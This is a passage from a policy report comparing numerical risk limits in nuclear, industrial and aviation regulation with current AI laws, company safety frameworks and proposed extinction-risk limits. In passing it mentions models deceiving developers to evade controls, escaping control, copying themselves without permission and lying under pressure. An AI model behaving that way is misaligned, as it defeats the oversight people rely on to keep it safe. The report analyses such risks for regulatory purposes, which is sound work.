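In the checklist, HSE values preventing one death at £1,336,800, a 2003 figure that covers medical costs, lost output and the human cost. Preventing the 0.005 deaths is therefore worth £6,684, and adding the injuries brings the total benefit to £9,283. HSE then multiplies this total by a disproportion factor, which is how many times the benefit the cost can be before it is grossly disproportionate. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case and uses 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

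Suppose the company is considering three safeguards, each of which would eliminate the risk:

| Cost of the safeguard | Cost divided by benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | 6 | The company should install it |
| £200,000 | 22 | The company has a weak case for refusing |
| £500,000 | 54 | The company can probably refuse |

The £200,000 safeguard is a borderline case, although it costs well over the £93,000 maximum. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the cost exceeds the maximum by a smaller factor, the calculation is not a compelling reason to refuse the safeguard, unless the company can show that it used cautious figures.

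The result depends heavily on the estimated chance of an explosion. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 per year, the benefit would be ten times larger, which would raise the maximum to about £930,000 and require the company to install even the £500,000 safeguard. An ALARP calculation therefore needs a probability estimate, just as a risk limit does. Small errors in the estimate matter less than they do for a risk limit, because the disproportion factor leaves a margin, but the calculation is not useful if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

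HSE doesn't let companies use such calculations to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. Nor can a company use one to avoid established good practice, unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. If good practice is to fit a relief valve to a certain kind of tank, the operator has to fit one even if it calculates that the valve is poor value.

### The nuclear regulator's paired levels

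The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, has turned the general framework into more detailed numbers that its inspectors use to judge an operator's safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets a basic safety level, above which risk is unacceptable, and a much lower regulatory focus level, below which inspectors should stop asking for improvements.

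| Harm from accidents | Basic safety level, per year | Regulatory focus level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert to someone off the site | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| A dose above 1,000 millisieverts to someone off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

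A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, and people in Britain receive an average of two to three a year, mostly from natural sources. The permitted frequency falls as the harm grows. The last row, which covers a disaster directly, is much stricter than HSE's general limit for industrial sites, because it requires an accident with twice as many deaths to be twenty times rarer.

ONR expects operators to meet the basic safety levels, but has allowed exceptions for old plants. A plant that misses the levels may keep running if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down. Reasonable effort can therefore excuse an old plant from the numerical limit for a time, although a plant can also be ruled out for missing the limit even when its operator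 has made every reasonable effort.

The upper boundary used to be described in firmer terms. In 1992 HSE, which then regulated nuclear sites, wrote that employers must meet certain basic standards whatever the cost, even if doing so put them out of business. *The new safety assessment principles*, by the consultancy Risktec, explains that in the 2006 edition of the principles the regulator renamed its "basic safety limits" as "levels" and, apart from limits set by law, treated all its numerical criteria as targets to meet as far as reasonably practicable. The 2026 draft calls the targets "risk indicators", and ONR states that the framework "has no legal status". An inspector can't order an improvement just because a plant misses a number, and has to rely on the operator's legal duties instead.

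ONR has also changed the lower boundary, which it previously called a basic safety objective. Inspectors and operators could easily read "objective" as something every plant should reach. ONR (2026) explains that the new levels only show inspectors where to direct their attention and are not targets for operators. It also proposes to relax several of them. For example, the level for the yearly dose to someone outside the site in normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts.

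These changes follow complaints that operators can never stop reducing risk under ALARP. A report quoted by Nuclear Engineering International called it a "ratchet" that can require ever-lower risks even when the benefits are negligible. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that ministers, rather than individual regulators, define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it would convene an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. ONR intends to update its numbers again once the panel reports.

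The complaint has some force, because the legal duty applies however small the remaining risk. A precaution that is too expensive today may become reasonably practicable when technology makes it cheaper, and the operator then has to consider it. A regulatory focus level limits what inspectors ask for, but Parliament has not changed the duty, so an operator whose risk is below that level cannot be certain a court would find that it had done enough.

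### One in a billion

Aviation regulators give probability a larger role in approving a design. Before an airliner enters service, the manufacturer lists the ways its systems could fail and classifies each by its worst effect. A *catastrophic failure condition* is one that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. American and European rules require every such condition to be "extremely improbable" and prohibit any single failure from causing one. In the regulators' guidance, "extremely improbable" means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour. The figure is one in ten million for "hazardous" conditions, which are less severe, and one in 100,000 for "major" conditions, which are less severe still.

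European guidance explains where the number came from. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally:

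$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \text{ per flight-hour.}$$

The famous figure therefore applies to each failure condition, while the total for the aircraft would be one in ten million. Regulators also needed an accident record to get the starting figure they divided.

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. Suppose two independent channels control the same surface on the wing, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

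$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000},$$

or one in ten billion, which is ten times better than the rule requires. But the calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If 1% of failures affect both channels, perhaps because they share a power supply, the chance of losing both is about one in ten million per hour, a hundred times worse than the rule allows. Engineers therefore also search the design for shared causes, such as a fire that could burn through both sets of wiring or a mechanic who could make the same mistake twice.

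### Why software gets a process instead

Software undermines this method because a second copy of a program contains the same errors as the first, so an input that makes one channel fail will also make the other fail. Writing two different programs does not fully solve the problem. In its 1992 discussion of back-up systems, HSE noted experiments in which designers working separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

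Software also doesn't have a failure rate in the way a pump does. Pumps wear out, and engineers can count how many fail. A programming error is present from the day somebody writes it but has no effect until the right circumstances arise. Engineers would need to know which errors remain to estimate how often that will happen, and they would already have corrected any they knew about. American guidance on the one-in-a-billion rule long stated that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left after development and testing.

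Manufacturers instead follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American aviation body RTCA that regulators accept as a way to get software approved. The worse the effect of a software failure would be, the more objectives developers must meet.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Required coverage of the code by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition shown to affect the outcome |
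| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement run |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The objectives cover planning, design, reviews, testing and control of changes. At the higher levels, engineers have to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, to find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. Someone other than the author has to do many of the checks.

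Level A requires stricter tests than level C. For example, a program might deploy a brake if the aircraft is on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C, one test with both conditions true would run the statement that deploys the brake. At level A, engineers must also test each condition without the other, to show that the brake doesn't deploy if either is false. These tests would reveal a program that ignores whether the aircraft is on the ground, which the level C test could miss.

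Meeting all 71 objectives does not entitle a manufacturer to claim a one-in-a-billion failure rate. The standard rules out using a software level as a failure rate in the safety calculation, on the grounds that existing methods of estimating software reliability do not give enough confidence. Some statisticians object that probability applies to software too, since chance determines which inputs a program receives. Their argument holds for modest reliability targets, but testing cannot practically demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation needs.

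Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, exposed a serious weakness in this process. A flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading. The code did what Boeing had specified, and checking code against its specification does not reveal that the specification is dangerous. Boeing had also classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. A failure's classification determines both how probable it may be and how rigorous the software process must be, so one mistaken judgement about severity can weaken both requirements.

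### When failure data are missing

British regulators use similar substitutes when they cannot calculate a risk. In 1992, HSE said that regulators should fix a definite standard where they can quantify a risk and use expert judgement where they cannot. For many toxic substances, HSE lacked the data to relate exposure at work to a probability of disease, so it limited the concentration in the air, a proxy that inspectors can measure. For the more dangerous substances, it combined this proxy with a duty of effort. It set the limit at a level that even the most difficult job could reasonably achieve, and required employers to go lower where they could.

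In a few cases HSE found no precaution it trusted. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure was so difficult to control. ONR likewise allows inspectors who are uncertain about a risk to concentrate on how bad an accident could be before relying on an estimate that it is unlikely.

Regulators in these regimes enforce numbers most firmly where parts fail often enough to supply data, or where an inspector can measure what is being limited. Elsewhere they require a process. Like aircraft software, frontier AI has no established failure rate, but the aviation process would be hard to transfer because it depends on engineers tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. Developers train an AI model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they have no specific code to check for a requirement such as refusing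 to help build a biological weapon.

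## What do AI laws and company frameworks require now?

The US states that regulate frontier AI require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The EU's code of practice goes further. A developer that signs it may release a model only after judging the risks acceptable, though the developer chooses the test of acceptability. Like aviation's software standard, these rules regulate a process, but an aircraft manufacturer has to meet objectives that somebody else wrote.

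### California's retreat from reasonable care

California came close to adopting a true reasonable-effort standard in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Each developer would also have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut its models down and, from 2026, an annual outside audit.

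SB 1047 also came close to setting a risk limit. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a critical harm. Suppose a developer had used every known safeguard and still saw a 1% annual chance that its model would help cause mass deaths. The developer could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and the state could reply that the risk was still unreasonable and the release unlawful. The bill gave no number, so a court would have had to decide.

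Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argues that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. Both objections are to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to cover, so they would apply equally to a bill that imposed a different duty on developers.

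A year later Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is no better than SB 1047 at covering dangerous small models, but it changes what developers must do. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the risks of using a model inside the company, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

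The words "due care" remain only in the law's opening findings, where the legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A court might use the findings to interpret the law, but they impose no duty.

SB 53 does not specify how low the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. A company's tests might show that its model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, while its framework promises only to "consider further safeguards as appropriate". If the company considers them, decides against them and publishes an accurate summary, it does not appear to have broken the law. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that releasing the model posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework without official approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification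 within 30 days.

A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law can therefore encourage developers to write that they "may" halt development, which is almost impossible to violate, instead of making a firm commitment to halt that they could easily break.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft that required annual outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires no audits. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's later analysis.

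### New York's copy and Illinois's audits

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced its text before it took effect, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies from 1 January 2027 and repeats California's duty almost word for word. The framework must cover the same ten subjects, although New York requires the description to be "in detail". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' required frameworks as identical.

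New York's negotiators dropped the outside audits in earlier drafts and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

The RAISE Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe in order to file one, whereas a nuclear operator must satisfy the NRC that its plant is safe before it gets a licence.

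California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report critical safety incidents, California within 15 days and the other two within 72 hours. The definition mostly covers incidents that have already injured or killed somebody. Theft of a model's weights does not count if nobody has yet been hurt. A model's escape from its developer's control that injures nobody counts only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The states will therefore collect few reports of near misses, which are the best evidence available about accidents too rare to count.

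Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028. Annual audits begin the same day, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

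The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's main section, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a framework permits the release of a model that gives terrorists substantial help, an auditor can confirm that the company followed the framework without judging that risk.

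Audits of this kind are still useful because they can find violations that outsiders can't see. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders noticed because the model card was supposed to be public. They could not have noticed a skipped internal security check, but an auditor with access to the company's records could have.

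Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because the leading developers will operate in all three states. If so, the Illinois audit is the part of that standard that goes beyond rules developers write for themselves.

### The EU's acceptance test

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies by other means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

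That chapter is the closest thing to a risk limit in any AI rule now in force. A developer must first identify its model's systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. It must then estimate the probability and severity of each harm and compare each risk with the acceptance criteria it set out in its framework. It may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

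The code allows the developer to express the probability as a percentage range, a verbal score such as "moderate", or a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high impact", so a number is optional. The acceptance criteria are normally tiers that the developer defines by what a model can do. In practice, the limit is usually a capability threshold that the developer chooses.

The code also requires a safety margin, to allow for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it helps novices complete 60% of the steps in a laboratory task. If the developer thinks its tests could understate the model's ability by 15 percentage points, it should treat a result of 45% as if it were 60%. This is sound engineering practice, but the code doesn't say how large the margin must be. AI developers have to guess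 how much their testers have missed, whereas bridge engineers can base their margin on measured variation in the strength of steel.

The most important difference from the American laws is that an EU regulator can reject the developer's judgement. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The strictness of the European test will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to tell a developer that its criteria are too weak.

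### Two federal proposals

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on AI on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These commitments concern how a company organises itself and do not set a level of risk. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for a company that ignores it.

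The draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let the federal government stop a release, which no American state can do. The government could use this power only if the danger met the severity threshold and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA. That list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which the state laws include. If the Commerce Department failed to persuade a federal judge, no other agency could step in, because the draft prohibits other agencies from suspending a model.

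The Commerce Department would rely on independent evaluators, who would register with it and periodically assess the companies and their models. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" they found. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the findings. According to Business Today, the draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so it could replace the Illinois audits before or soon after they begin.

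It is hard to show that this kind of danger is "imminent". Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could help novices make a pathogen, and estimates a 5% chance that somebody will use it to kill thousands in the next three years. Most regulators would consider that intolerable, but a danger spread over three years is not imminent in the ordinary sense, and a judge might refuse to suspend the model until there was evidence of a plot.

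### Severity thresholds in the legal texts

In the American texts, the figures for deaths and damage are all severity thresholds.

| Text | Harm that counts | How likely it must be | What the threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, at least $500 million in damage | "Unreasonable risk" | Which harms a release must not unreasonably risk |
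| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Which risks a framework must address |
| EU code of practice | No figure | The developer estimates it, in numbers or words | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable, imminent risk" | When the government may ask a judge to halt a model |

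None of these texts sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The EU code comes closest because it mentions percentages as one way for a developer to express an estimate, but it sets no maximum for that estimate. The figures in the state laws concern computing power, revenue, deadlines and fines.

The words in the third column do exclude some risks. A "foreseeable" risk is one a sensible person could anticipate, and a "material" risk is one large enough to matter. A 1-in-100 annual chance of killing 60 people would surely be material and a 1-in-10-billion chance surely would not, but the states give developers no guidance on the range in between. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that New York's legislators once considered a test that covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Taken literally, this would have excluded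 almost every catastrophic risk, since hardly anyone thinks a particular model will probably cause a catastrophe.

The severity thresholds are also narrower than they look. The states count only harm from a single incident, so a hundred separate frauds of $20 million each would not reach $1 billion. New York specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The harm must also result from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or from a model evading control. If a hospital's AI system recommended the wrong dose of a drug and 60 patients died, the accident would probably fall outside the definition, even though it killed more than 50 people.

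### What companies have written into their frameworks

The states require each developer to follow its own framework, so the frameworks largely determine what the law requires. Twelve companies published frameworks after making commitments at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds.

OpenAI has one of the most precise thresholds. Its framework treats AI self-improvement as critical if the company achieves a generational improvement in its models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. If a generation took ten months in 2024, the threshold would be two months. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether OpenAI had crossed it. But the company would not know until the acceleration had lasted for months, so the warning would come late.

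Most thresholds are much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often promise to act when a model provides "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, but don't define "meaningful". Google DeepMind's framework sets no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, because the company considers its thresholds in this area exploratory.

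Several frameworks also measure risk relative to what competitors do. Meta promises to stop development only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise lapses if a rival's model would enable the same scenario. The version of Anthropic's policy that the study examined allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. This reasoning may be correct for each company alone, but if every company adopts it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A developer that lowers its safeguards under such a clause still complies with its framework.

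Some companies use benchmark cut-offs. xAI's framework of August 2025 permits the release of a model if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. Another cut-off requires the model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These are real numerical conditions for release, and a third party could verify them, but they are not probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose a would-be attacker asks 50 restricted questions and the model answers each with an independent probability of 1 in 20. The chance that it answers at least one is

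$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

Whether that answer leads to any deaths depends on how useful it is and what the attacker can do with it, and the cut-off measures neither. The questions also would not be independent in practice. A model that refuses one question about a pathogen will often refuse the next, and a single trick that defeats the safeguard may give the attacker all 50 answers.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, state some conclusions about catastrophic risks in words such as "low" and "very low". One reader could reasonably take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. These ratings can still have legal consequences, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company published "very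 low" while its own safety team thought the risk was high, the state could have a case. The state would struggle to prove the statement false if the dispute were about whether 1 in 1,000 counts as "very low".

A developer can also find that a model is below a capability threshold while giving a serious warning about it. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is a yes-or-no test, so a model just below it gets the same result as a harmless one.

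Companies define severe harm differently from the law. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's starts at harm to thousands of people. The state laws require frameworks to address an attack that kills 80 people, but such an attack would fall below both companies' thresholds. To separate its legal commitments from its voluntary ones, Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 alongside its older, fuller policy.

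### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. For each criterion, a researcher scored the framework from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it could hardly be better. Two other researchers checked that the scores were consistent across companies. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something.

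| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The last column includes the marks for setting a risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Most companies describe the outcomes they want to prevent, and Meta scored 75% for doing so in words. Scores were much lower on the criterion for combining severity with probability, where the highest was 10%. Meta received that score for saying it hoped research would make risks and benefits easier to quantify. OpenAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding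 models, received it for putting rough figures on severe harm.

A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. It would score 39% on risk analysis, the lowest of the four areas. Developers could improve their governance quickly by adopting one another's practices, since some already have a senior risk officer or regular audits, but none has a probability-based risk tolerance that the others could copy.

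The scores need some caution. The criteria come from an earlier paper that shares an author with the study, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers also judged whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company could have scored well for stating an absurdly high tolerance for mass deaths. They seem too harsh in giving no company more than 10% for numerical targets on safeguards against misuse, since xAI's 1-in-20 rule is such a target, though a weak one.

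The finding about probability is more reliable than the rankings because anyone can check it by searching twelve public documents for a number. But it describes the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic replaced its policy, which had the highest score in the study, in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate.

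## What numbers have been proposed for AI, and where would they come from?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that developers should have to show, before releasing a system, that its chance of causing human extinction is about 1 in 100 million per year or less. Company frameworks leave out this kind of number. Established ways of setting safety targets can produce a figure thousands of times looser or stricter than Russell's. They differ because they rest on different judgements about how much risk people should tolerate, and none of them depends on how dangerous AI actually is.

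### Russell's 1 in 100 million

Russell starts from the risk people accept from nuclear power. Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him as saying that if people accept a 1 in 10 million annual chance of a meltdown, "an acceptable chance of extinction has got to be one in 100 million", or even one in a billion. He sounded more tentative in January 2026, when he said the standard should be "perhaps" 1 in 100 million per year, according to *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a question-and-answer session. Both figures are orders of magnitude, not the results of a calculation. Russell would set looser limits for lesser harms, and suggested that people might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month.

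The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had already called for quantitative safety bounds in 2023. A bound is an upper limit, so a developer could satisfy one by showing that the risk is below it, without estimating the risk exactly.

Russell has consistently argued that developers should carry the burden of proof. In a written statement to US senators, he said they should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. In *AI* (2024), a talk to safety researchers, he asked for proof that a system will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. He chose specific behaviours because "safe" is too vague to prove. An inspector could also observe a model crossing one of these lines, but could not observe a probability of extinction. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence,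 Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that in September 2026 he compared his proposal to a barrier across a track, which a developer passes only by showing that its system has the necessary safety properties.

Russell says companies reply that they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so governments should not impose one. He answers that nobody would accept this argument from the makers of medicines, buildings or aircraft. He said in 2024 that if developers can't make confident statements about their systems, it is because of the technology they chose to build.

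Russell has given different figures for how far AI is from his standard. He told Whitworth that current systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. A few months later he said they were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Dividing a 10% to 50% chance of extinction by his annual limit of 1 in 100 million gives the larger range, but those percentages are not annual. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade averages more than 1% per year, about a million times Russell's limit. If that estimate is even roughly right, correcting the error makes no practical difference.

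### Which nuclear number?

The nuclear figure in Russell's argument also varies by source. Whitworth gives 1 in 10 million per year for a meltdown, and Mint reports that European plants must keep their failure risk below that level. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives 1 in a million. The US benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 100 times looser than Koch's figure and 1,000 times looser than Whitworth's.

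Much of the confusion comes from treating core melts, radioactive releases and deaths as the same event. A core melt does not always release much radioactive material, and a release does not always kill anybody. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant.

| Event | US benchmark |
|---|---|
| Severe damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
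| Large release before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Large release at any time | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
| Prompt death of an average person living within a mile | 1 in 2,000,000 per year |

Koch's 1 in a million matches the American guideline for a large radioactive release. The 1 in 10 million figure is closest to the level at which British nuclear inspectors should stop asking for improvements against accidents that kill 100 or more people. Neither of these nuclear standards is a limit on how often meltdowns may happen.

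Reactors also do not appear to have achieved 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years. At 1 in 10 million, 400 reactors would have one meltdown every 25,000 years on average.

Russell's argument also depends on how much stricter the limit for extinction should be than the limit for a meltdown, so correcting the nuclear figure alone does not produce a better number for AI. He makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, which would give 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million if applied to the US benchmark. But extinction is far more than 100 times worse than a meltdown. According to Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell puts the Chernobyl death toll at about 4,000. Extinction would kill 8 billion people,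 or two million times as many. Even if every meltdown were as deadly as Chernobyl, making the limit stricter in proportion to the deaths would give 1 in 20 billion. The nuclear comparison is therefore compatible with almost any limit, and a regulator would need some other way to choose one.

### A fraction of everyday risk

The NRC's health objective limits the risk of prompt death to 0.1% of the risk of accidental death, or 1 in 2 million per year. The same number can serve as a limit on extinction, because each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone equals the chance that it happens. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators have instead copied one another and settled on a 1 in a million annual risk of death for an individual, which would permit a 1 in a million chance of extinction per year.

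This method produces absurd results for smaller disasters. If an AI-assisted attack killed 1,000 people, and everyone on Earth were equally likely to be among them, each person's chance of dying in it would be 1 in 8 million. Four such attacks could then happen every year without anyone's risk exceeding 1 in 2 million. For AI, the objective would need a separate limit on events that kill many people at once.

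### Natural catastrophes

Koch reports another justification for Russell's number, that 1 in 100 million is about the risk of extinction from an asteroid. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago. One such impact in that time suggests an annual chance somewhere near 1 in 100 million, but a single event is weak evidence for a rate, and some humans might survive an impact that large.

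Asteroids are not the only natural danger. Human survival so far gives a rough ceiling on all of them together. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, the chance of lasting this long would have been

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{300{,}000} \approx 5\%.$$

So the natural extinction rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, and it could be much lower. This reasoning may underestimate the rate, since only a species that survived could look back at its record.

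A regulator would still have to decide how large the risk from AI may be relative to the natural risk. If AI were allowed to be as dangerous as asteroids, the limit would be 1 in 100 million. Applying the NRC's fraction of 0.1% would lower that to 1 in 100 billion. Applying the same fraction to the ceiling inferred from how long humans have survived also gives 1 in 100 million, so two quite different arguments happen to produce Russell's number.

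It is unclear why a natural risk should set the standard for AI. Nobody chose the asteroid risk, and it brings no benefit. Governments also pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, which suggests people would reduce this risk if they could. The comparison does show how much risk a limit would let AI add to the dangers humanity already faces, and a limit of 1 in 100 million would allow a modest addition.

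### A curve that falls as deaths rise

Regulators who worry about large accidents often draw a curve with the number of deaths on one axis and the permitted frequency on the other. A simple version is

$$F(N) = F_0 \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $F(N)$ is the highest permitted frequency of an accident that kills $N$ or more people, and $F_0$ is the limit already chosen for $N_0$ deaths. The exponent $a$ expresses how much worse the regulator considers one large accident than many small ones. If $a=1$, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If $a=2$, it must be a hundred times rarer.

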